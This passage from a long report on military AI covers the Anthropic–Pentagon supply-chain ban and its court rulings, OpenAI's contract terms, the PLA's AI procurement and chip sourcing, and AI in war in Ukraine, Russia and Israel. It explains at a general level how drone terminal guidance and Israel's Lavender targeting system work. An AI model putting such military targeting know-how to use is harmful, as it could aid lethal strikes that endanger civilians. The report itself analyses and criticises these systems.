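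The different wording explains only part of the conflict, because the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the company's advocacy and the ban, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. It noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public campaigning on AI safety. That is good evidence that the refusal to sign was the department's main motive. But speech probably played some part, because Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that made it a risk.

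The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none that could excuse denying Anthropic a hearing before the ban. The D.C. Circuit pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the breakdown. But the department had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the military used it in that war.

### What the ban has achieved

Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the one under section 4713 remains in force, so contractors still have to keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the order covers. Nobody is sure how far that extends, since a contractor's accounting software might run on Claude and serve both military and civilian customers. The National Law Review analysis expects some companies to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

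On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Courts grant few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

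The ban did not make Anthropic drop either of its limits, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion. The government still wanted its products. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency began using it, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. The ban may have had more effect on other companies, which now know how much they could lose by refusing. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and few smaller suppliers could survive a comparable loss.

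### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. These look like Anthropic's restrictions plus one more, but OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes.

The two positions are compatible because OpenAI's limits depend on existing law and policy. In the contract extracts OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applies wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its limits. But Pentagon policy at the time did not ban autonomous weapons; it required senior officials to review most of them and commanders to exercise appropriate human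 judgement over the use of force. A weapon that passed the review could therefore be acceptable under OpenAI's terms and forbidden under Anthropic's. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI may be in a better position to notice a breach than Anthropic was. It said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". However, OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, and outsiders cannot judge the protections without the full contract.

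The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also hurt OpenAI. A safety system that blocks a request changes what the product does, and under the majority's reading the reason for blocking it would not matter. If the department objected to a block, it could make much the same case against OpenAI that it made against Anthropic.

### Who should decide

The government holds that elected leaders should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. Someone also has to interpret a supplier's restrictions, for example by deciding when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. If the supplier decides, a private company is ruling on military operations. If several suppliers each set their own restrictions, the limits on American forces would depend on which company's model an officer was using.

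Anthropic holds that a supplier may decline to sell for a use it considers wrong or unsafe. An aircraft maker that refuses to approve its plane for an untested manoeuvre is not taking command of the air force, and it probably knows better than the pilot when the wings will fail. The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because the worry there is that the model would work. In practice, "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers have approved in secret. If the law does not yet address what AI can do, a promise to obey it does little to protect the people under surveillance.

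These principles conflict less than the two sides suggested. The government can decide how to fight without being entitled to every company's help, as long as it can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors", and by September other companies' models had taken over most of Claude's classified work. Lin did not question the department's right to change supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The department needed a different contractor, and could have hired one without a supply chain designation or an order to shun Anthropic.

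The government's argument would be much stronger if only one company could provide something essential to the armed forces, because that company's refusal would then amount to a veto. Even then, Congress should decide when the state may compel such a company and within what limits. The 2018 law was a poor substitute for such legislation, because it allowed Hegseth to exclude the supplier but not to obtain the model.

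## China's military and state AI programmes

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. A Chinese AI company could not expect a similar win, because the Communist Party controls the courts and a 2017 law obliges every organisation to support state intelligence work. Even so, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), get much of their AI by posting notices on a public procurement website that invite companies to bid. Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's AI programme comes from those notices.

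### Intelligentised warfare and military-civil fusion

The PLA divides its modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation supplies modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, "informatisation" connects them through networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to make sense of the data. Intelligentised warfare is the kind of war the PLA expects to fight as the third stage advances. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that in such a war, Chinese planners aim to paralyse an enemy by striking the points its forces depend on, such as communications networks, sensors and command posts. They want AI to find those points in large amounts of data and to speed up the decision to strike.

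Chinese leaders have publicly set out their ambitions for AI, including its military use, for years. In its AI development plan of July 2017, the State Council (China's cabinet) aimed to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry, science and public services, but it also proposes using AI for command decisions, war simulations and military equipment. In a 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". For the 2026–2030 five-year plan, Party leaders called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and of ways to counter them.

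Military-civil fusion is the policy of making civilian technology, companies and universities useful to the armed forces. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence agenda. The policy is meant to bring civilian technology into the PLA and to make the state's defence companies compete for contracts. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

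The PLA needs civilian suppliers because state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentisation requires. The Pentagon brought Google into Project Maven in 2017 for much the same reason.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and Bresnick work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has published the most detailed studies of PLA purchasing. For the 2025 study, they and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They included anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, from language models to data collection and smart manufacturing. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the table covers the 338 that won two or more.

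| Type of supplier | Top winner (number of contracts) | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | China Electronics Technology Group (90) | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | iFlytek Digital (20) | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

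State-owned companies still get most of the money, but companies that report no state ownership won more contracts (764) than either of the other groups. They make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The researchers relied on what companies say about themselves, so some may have closer links to the state than they report. Even so, the PLA is clearly buying well beyond its traditional suppliers. Most of the newer suppliers are not under US sanctions, which makes it harder for Washington to cut off the PLA's supply.

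Only 2,090 of the notices list a price, and those contracts total $535.5 million over two years. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026 alone. That is about 50 times the annual Chinese figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because most of the American figure is for drone aircraft and the Chinese one leaves out all classified contracts. A 2021 CSET study estimated that the two armed forces spent roughly the same amount on AI. The trend in Chinese contracting is clearer than the total. The PLA published 1,039 of these award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of a fifth.

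Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years to see what it wants AI for. Many were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what to do, as Maven does. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other units wanted to predict social unrest from news and social media, generate and detect deepfakes, or find weaknesses in computer networks. A good deal of the surveillance equipment seems to be for watching the PLA's own bases and perhaps its own soldiers. One request was for a tool that could search a phone's payment records for signs of gambling.

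Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines. According to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report*, the Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, was the first to confirm that China has deployed the DF-27. This missile has an estimated range of up to 8,000 km, and one version can attack ships. To use it against a ship, the PLA must also find and track the target, which can travel a long way while the missile is being prepared and fired. AI that picks out a carrier in satellite images or sonar data could therefore add more to China's power than a better chatbot would.

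The Pentagon called China's recent build-up "historic", as Noury (2025) reported in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. The Pentagon's report covers events only up to early 2025, so it contains little about the PLA's adoption of the newest language models, most of which came later.

The procurement requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether it received it. Most had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. They look like experiments, and the PLA probably expects a good share of them to fail. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises the researchers' view that Beijing is betting on many small, cumulative gains rather than waiting for a breakthrough. That is a sensible way to buy a new technology if the buyer keeps the tools that work and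 drops the rest, but outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA does this.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with a cheap model that could compete with leading American ones. It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run them on their own computers. PLA units soon began issuing procurement notices for tools built on them. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these notices over six months, and private companies had won most of the contracts. In a separate investigation published in The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reporters saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek but only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

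The requests cover office work and fighting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Other requests were for systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda.

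This is strong evidence that the PLA wants these models and is paying companies to adapt them. Three teams of researchers found similar notices, and the PLA had no obvious reason to publish thousands of fake ones. But all three teams relied on what the PLA chose to make public. Reuters could not verify every tender Cheung had seen, and outsiders can no longer check the requests in the Wish List study, because the requests have gone offline and the researchers withheld the references. The scale is also uncertain. The procurement platform carries about 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen mentions of DeepSeek in six months are a tiny share.

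Evidence that the tools work is much weaker. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take a team of human planners 48 hours. That would give the team about 17 seconds per scenario, or less than three minutes if ten people divided up the work, so the comparison can hardly be with careful human planning. Reuters could not verify the claim. The state arms maker Norinco has publicly demonstrated a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that drives itself at 50 km/h on support missions, but this doesn't show that any army unit uses it.

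The notices also do not show how far DeepSeek itself is involved. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but the notices do not prove it, because a contractor can download an open model and adapt it without the developer's help or knowledge. DeepSeek could not enforce limits like Anthropic's on a PLA unit that runs its own copy.

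PLA authors disagree about how useful the models are. Cheung and Lau describe enthusiasts at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, who say DeepSeek needs less computing power than its rivals and could run on drones that have lost contact with base. Authors at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy were more cautious, judging DeepSeek's R1 model too big for small drones and warning that V3, which they called more compact, sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. But R1 and V3 are the same size, according to DeepSeek's specifications. The academy's authors may have meant a smaller model derived from one of them, but the mistake is a reason for caution about both sides' technical claims. Other defence researchers complained of uneven response times and of tests too small to prove anything.

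Chinese military researchers have also used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese ones, as Reuters found in more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). This technique, called distillation, gives the new model some of the old one's abilities without requiring access to its weights. Two Republican committee chairmen in Congress have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale through fake accounts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Chinese government rejects such accusations.

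### Chips, data and officers

Since 2022, US export controls have made the most advanced AI chips hard for China to buy, but the PLA has continued to obtain them. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies, including shell firms. Some suppliers hid American chips inside servers sold as Chinese. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the supply.

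Individual requests are for small numbers of chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reported that Nvidia's spokesman said advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips. Sixteen are too few to train a frontier model, but the laboratory didn't need to train one because Chinese companies had already trained such models and released the weights. Sixteen chips are enough to run a mid-sized model and adapt it to military work.

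The controls therefore affect the PLA mainly through the commercial developers whose models it uses. Those developers have relied heavily on foreign hardware. Billman, in *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. She also cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024.

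Chinese chips are improving but are expensive to make. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is estimated to pay 40 to 50% more than Taiwan's TSMC for a comparable manufacturing process and to get only about a third as many usable chips from it, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. Military researchers are slowly moving to Huawei's chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Some of the Nvidia chips may date from before the ban. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology has said the restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

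In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the controls by opening a way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip that the Biden administration's export rules had barred. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to separate the buyers from the armed forces. The argument holds even if every chip stays with its civilian buyer, because the PLA can use models that those buyers train on the chips and release openly.

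Data may be harder for the PLA to get than chips. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has no recent combat records like those the Pentagon has from Iraq, Afghanistan and Iran. Exercises and simulations can fill some of the gap, but they reflect what their designers expect an enemy to do. Several of the requests that Probasco and colleagues examined were for gathering data to train AI later, such as data on the ocean's temperature and salinity, which affect sonar.

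Chinese military writers use the phrase "peace disease" for the bad habits of an army without recent combat experience. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from the phrase and examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. The PLA's own newspapers have long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government acknowledged that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

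Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of its officers is one reason the PLA wants decision-support software so badly. The software might show a weak officer options he would have missed. But an officer who cannot judge a situation himself is badly placed to notice when the software is wrong. Even experienced American staff failed to catch an error in their own database in the Minab school strike. The PLA is also short of experienced top leaders after purges that removed more than 100 senior officers, many over corruption in buying weapons.

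### Does Beijing have an AGI project?

Some American officials and analysts believe that China is racing to build AGI under state direction, or soon will be. They usually cite official statements, state funding and control over people. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of *tongyong* AI seriously. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as an ordinary chatbot. The meeting came a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so the Politburo may well have meant general-purpose AI.

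In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, proposed that China treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme under Mao that produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. His proposal suggests that he didn't think China had a national AGI project yet.

The Chinese state's investments include a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) set up in 2024 and an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan set up in 2025. These funds invest in many companies, which is how a government supports an industry, whereas a project to build AGI in one place would need far more concentrated spending.

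In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. The government evidently regards these people as strategic assets, but it would want to prevent leaks and defections whether they were building AGI or just valuable commercial products.

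Many China specialists infer from government policies that Beijing sees AI much as it saw electricity or the internet, as a technology whose benefits depend on how widely people use it. Their evidence comes mainly from the government's instructions to officials. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI work should focus on applications. That August the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. CSET has translated a guide urging Chinese governments to use AI models for paperwork, surveillance and predicting natural disasters.

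Evidence about the developers supports the same conclusion. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial companies rather than the government are building China's most capable models. The state supervises those companies, for example by requiring security reviews of public chatbots, and its armed forces use their models. The state would be a commanding partner if officials decided what the leading companies train, but nobody has shown that they do. The companies also keep publishing model weights. If Beijing were counting on AGI to give it lasting dominance, it would have good reason to stop them, because the United States can download the models too.

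A secret project is still possible, since the procurement website would not list it and a government can promote chatbots across local government while secretly funding one laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for a single developer to match the Americans. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips in 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States, and estimated that the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. On those figures, Beijing would need only about 2% of China's chips to match one such run, although many Chinese chips are weaker and the largest runs have probably grown since.

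A centralised Chinese project is feasible, but that isn't evidence that one exists. The public record is consistent with a government that mainly wants AI to be widely used and could try to centralise development later. The first signs of such a change would probably be China's AI companies losing chips and senior researchers to one favoured laboratory, or no longer releasing the weights of their best models.

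## Programmes of other governments and their use in war

China has not yet used its military AI in a war. Ukraine, Russia and Israel have all used AI in combat without needing to build a frontier model. They rely most on small, specialised programs, some of which run on a computer inside a drone.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Most of Ukraine's short-range attack drones are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and Russian forces try to jam these signals. When jamming cuts the link, it often does so in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is flying low and the jammer may be on the target vehicle.

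Terminal guidance gets round this problem. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on board then finds the target in each new video frame and steers towards it, so the attack no longer depends on the radio. The simplest versions follow a patch of pixels. A model trained on labelled pictures can also recognise what the target is, such as a tank, which helps the drone find it again after smoke or trees have hidden it. Ukrainian engineers often build on free, open-source vision software, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This keeps down the cost of a drone that is used only once.

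Trench Art, a publication that follows the war, says AI guidance reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range strike drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem. At short range, some of the credit belongs to fibre-optic cables, which both armies also use to control drones and which jammers cannot affect. Cables are no use on a flight of 200 km, which is about the range of Ukraine's Hornet drone. A defence source told Janes, a military intelligence publisher, in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of those strikes used AI guidance. That would be about 110 Hornets a day, though the figure comes from one unnamed person.

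AI guidance for drones spread because it is cheap. An FPV drone costs about $400, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*, and DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI-guided drones revolutionize modern warfare* (2024) gives a price of $50 to $100 for a guidance module made by a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law. Even at $100, the module pays for itself if it raises the number of hits by a quarter, say from 40 per hundred drones to 50. The company claims the module can multiply the success rate by up to four, and it would still be worth buying even if the true gain were far smaller.

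It is hard to draw more precise conclusions from published hit rates. The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company backed by Eric Schmidt, reportedly makes a direct hit more than 70% of the time, but the rate depends on how strong the jamming is, whether failed launches count, and what the crews aim at. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* noted that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. They may have improved since then, but a high hit rate against parked vehicles would be weak evidence that they can hit moving ones.

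Ukraine also uses cheap drones to shoot down the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against its cities. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that a Patriot missile costs over $3 million, a Shahed as little as $35,000, and an interceptor drone $3,000 to $5,000. President Zelenskyy says that over 60% of interceptor drones succeed, and at that rate each Shahed shot down costs Ukraine about $5,000 to $8,300 in interceptors. This is far less than the price of a Patriot missile, but the figures cover interceptor drones in general, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

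### Battlefield data as an asset

Ukraine has several years of labelled images from a real war, which richer states cannot easily buy. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, taken mainly from the army's battle-management system, DELTA. Each frame is a single image, though some headlines call them videos. The labels make the frames valuable because they show where the tank or infantryman is. By comparison, the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on half a million hours of footage (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

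In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that up to a dozen British companies will be able to train models there. They work inside a secure system and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its soldiers. Access is free, but the companies must license the resulting software to Ukraine's army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, a summary of a New York Times report. Denmark has since joined the platform.

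Ukraine's own companies have a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, which the government set up with Palantir. They can train and test their algorithms there, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026) in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat* reports that more than 130 companies have used it to build over 1,000 models for intercepting aircraft and drones, and that the government plans to merge the two platforms.

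The head of one company that trained a model on Avengers told the New York Times that the model's rate of false signals in training was below 5%. If he meant that it wrongly flags up to one harmless object in 20, a drone that flew over 200 civilian lorries could mark up to ten of them as targets. Most AI drones still need a person to confirm each strike, and that person might catch such mistakes. But both armies have also used small numbers of fully autonomous drones. A Russian one killed three people in a southern Ukrainian town in July, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, which also relayed the New York Times report. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister who oversaw Avengers, has set up an investment fund to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the battlefield in 2027.

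Much less is public about the Russian side. According to 24 Канал's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, Russia is gathering combat data to improve automatic target lock, but it is unclear how much it shares with China or Iran. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets on its own, carried a small Nvidia computer of a kind sold for robots. Export controls on the large chips used in data centres do little to stop this, because a drone needs only a cheap module that thousands of civilian customers also buy.

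### How Lavender and the Gospel reportedly work

Israel has used AI mainly to decide what to attack. Its Lavender system rates people, and another system, the Gospel, picks out buildings. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine for its article *‘Lavender’* (2024).

Engineers first gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which traits they shared. The head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a book and gave examples of such traits, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Lavender then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the traits it had learned and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.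 Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) draws on a 2023 lecture by a Unit 8200 officer to identify the probable method as "positive unlabeled learning". The program has confirmed examples only of militants. Everyone else is unlabelled and could be a militant or a civilian, so someone has to investigate a sample by hand to find out how often the program is wrong.

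According to the officers, about two weeks into the war commanders let officers act on Lavender's list without examining the evidence behind each name. Analysts had first checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked targets' phones and alerted the army when the targets entered their family homes, where aircraft bombed them. Two of the officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

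If 10% of the 37,000 were mistakes, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack them all. The real number could have been higher. One officer said that on days when targets ran short, they lowered the threshold. People with lower scores are more likely to be marked by mistake, so an error rate measured at one threshold cannot be assumed to hold at a lower one. The result of the check also depended on who counted as belonging to Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of "Hamas operatives" used in training included civil defence workers.

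The Israel Defense Forces deny most of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers assess the likely civilian harm of each strike. The denial about AI is hard to accept, because in the Unit 8200 lecture the officer described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that Israel had first used in 2021. The lecture does not show how carefully people checked the results in 2023. Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully test the claims without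 access to the systems, but finds more evidence of speed than of accuracy.

Less is known about how the Gospel works. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method. Its targets reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said that in the 2021 Gaza conflict an AI system produced 100 targets a day and the army attacked half of them. Before that, intelligence staff had produced about 50 a year in Gaza, he said in an interview quoted by Just Security, an American law and policy journal.

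### Did AI cause the scale of the bombing?

By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reports that the total was over 22,000 by mid-December. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that Israel could not have killed so many people without AI. He reports that two days into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. He argues that AI supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions that lawyers could defend.

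The second part of his argument is more convincing than the first. In the same account, Netanyahu answered that he did not care about targets and wanted the army to bring down buildings. Air forces flattened cities long before computers could suggest targets, and Israel had the bombs and aircraft to do so. But an army that claims to attack only military targets needs a reason for each strike, and software can supply reasons much faster than analysts can. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch says suspicion scores conflict with the law's presumption that a person is a civilian, because they can turn ordinary behaviour into a reason to attack.

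A more recent figure shows how easily these statistics mislead. At a London conference, an executive of the Israeli arms maker Elbit showed a slide crediting the Tzayad system with 850,000 "real-time intel targets" between October 2023 and the end of 2025. A former Pentagon targeting adviser said it was hard to assess even 50 targets a day properly, let alone 1,000. Elbit then said the number covered all kinds of activity in the system, not actual enemy targets. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata* relays the story from the Guardian. The executive also said Tzayad had cut the time to deliver fire support from 40–50 minutes to 1–7. But Elbit won its contract to upgrade Tzayad with AI only in 2026, so much of the gain probably came from digital maps and faster communications.

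### Britain, France and NATO try to limit dependence

Israel's army also relies on American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. European governments worry that a supplier, or the US government, could cut off their services too.

Britain has mostly accepted the risk. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised over £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network meant to let any sensor pass a target to any suitable weapon. The army has tested an early part, ASGARD, with troops on NATO's eastern flank, according to the UK government's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. The army wants to become ten times as lethal within ten years,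 but lethality has no agreed unit, so progress would be hard to check. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million.

NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for its military headquarters. The purchase took about six months, which is fast for an alliance of 32 countries. Developing a European alternative would have taken years.

France has gone furthest in keeping military AI under national control, and in May 2024 it set up AMIAD, a defence ministry agency for AI, for that purpose. In December 2025 AMIAD awarded a three-year agreement to the French developer Mistral. The agreement covers models, assistants and document search tools, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission can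 use them, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Airbus won a separate €50 million contract to put AI into weapons and information systems with less reliance on non-European suppliers, according to SatNews' *Airbus Defence and Space Awarded €50 Million Framework* (2025).

The French agreement allows the ministry to run Mistral's models on its own computers, which may protect the ministry more than Mistral's nationality does. In the American lawsuit, Anthropic showed that it could not alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had already installed, and a French buyer could ask an American company for the same arrangement. A domestic developer still helps, because a foreign supplier could withhold the next version. However, Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, so France still depends on the United States for hardware.

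### Smaller programmes

An Indian general said in October 2025 that the AI tools his army had used against Pakistan that May were 94% accurate, a figure outsiders cannot check. Japan is spending about ¥100 billion in fiscal 2026 on SHIELD, a plan to defend its coasts with uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar said its uncrewed fighter, the Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile.

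South Korea is paying companies to develop national AI models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, from the programme because part of Naver's model came from Alibaba's Qwen. In the Gulf, an Abu Dhabi government institute trains the Falcon models, which makes the United Arab Emirates one of the few states that own a developer of large models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025.

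| State or alliance | Lead body | Main programme | Latest budget figure | Trains its own frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Ministry of Defence | Avengers AI Labs and Brave1 Dataroom | No separate public total | No |
| Russia | Ministry of Defence | AI-guided attack drones | No separate public total | No |
| Israel | Ministry of Defence and Unit 8200 | Lavender and the Gospel | Secret | No |
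| United Kingdom | Ministry of Defence | Digital targeting web | Over £1 billion (2025 plan) | No |
| France | AMIAD | Agreement with Mistral | About €300 million a year for AMIAD (2024 plan) | No; Mistral trains large models privately |
| NATO | Allied Command Operations | Maven Smart System NATO | Price not disclosed | No |
| India | Defence AI Council | Military AI projects | About ₹1 billion a year | No |
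| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | National AI models | About 530 billion won | No; the state subsidises private developers |
| Japan | Ministry of Defense | SHIELD | About ¥100 billion (fiscal 2026) | No |
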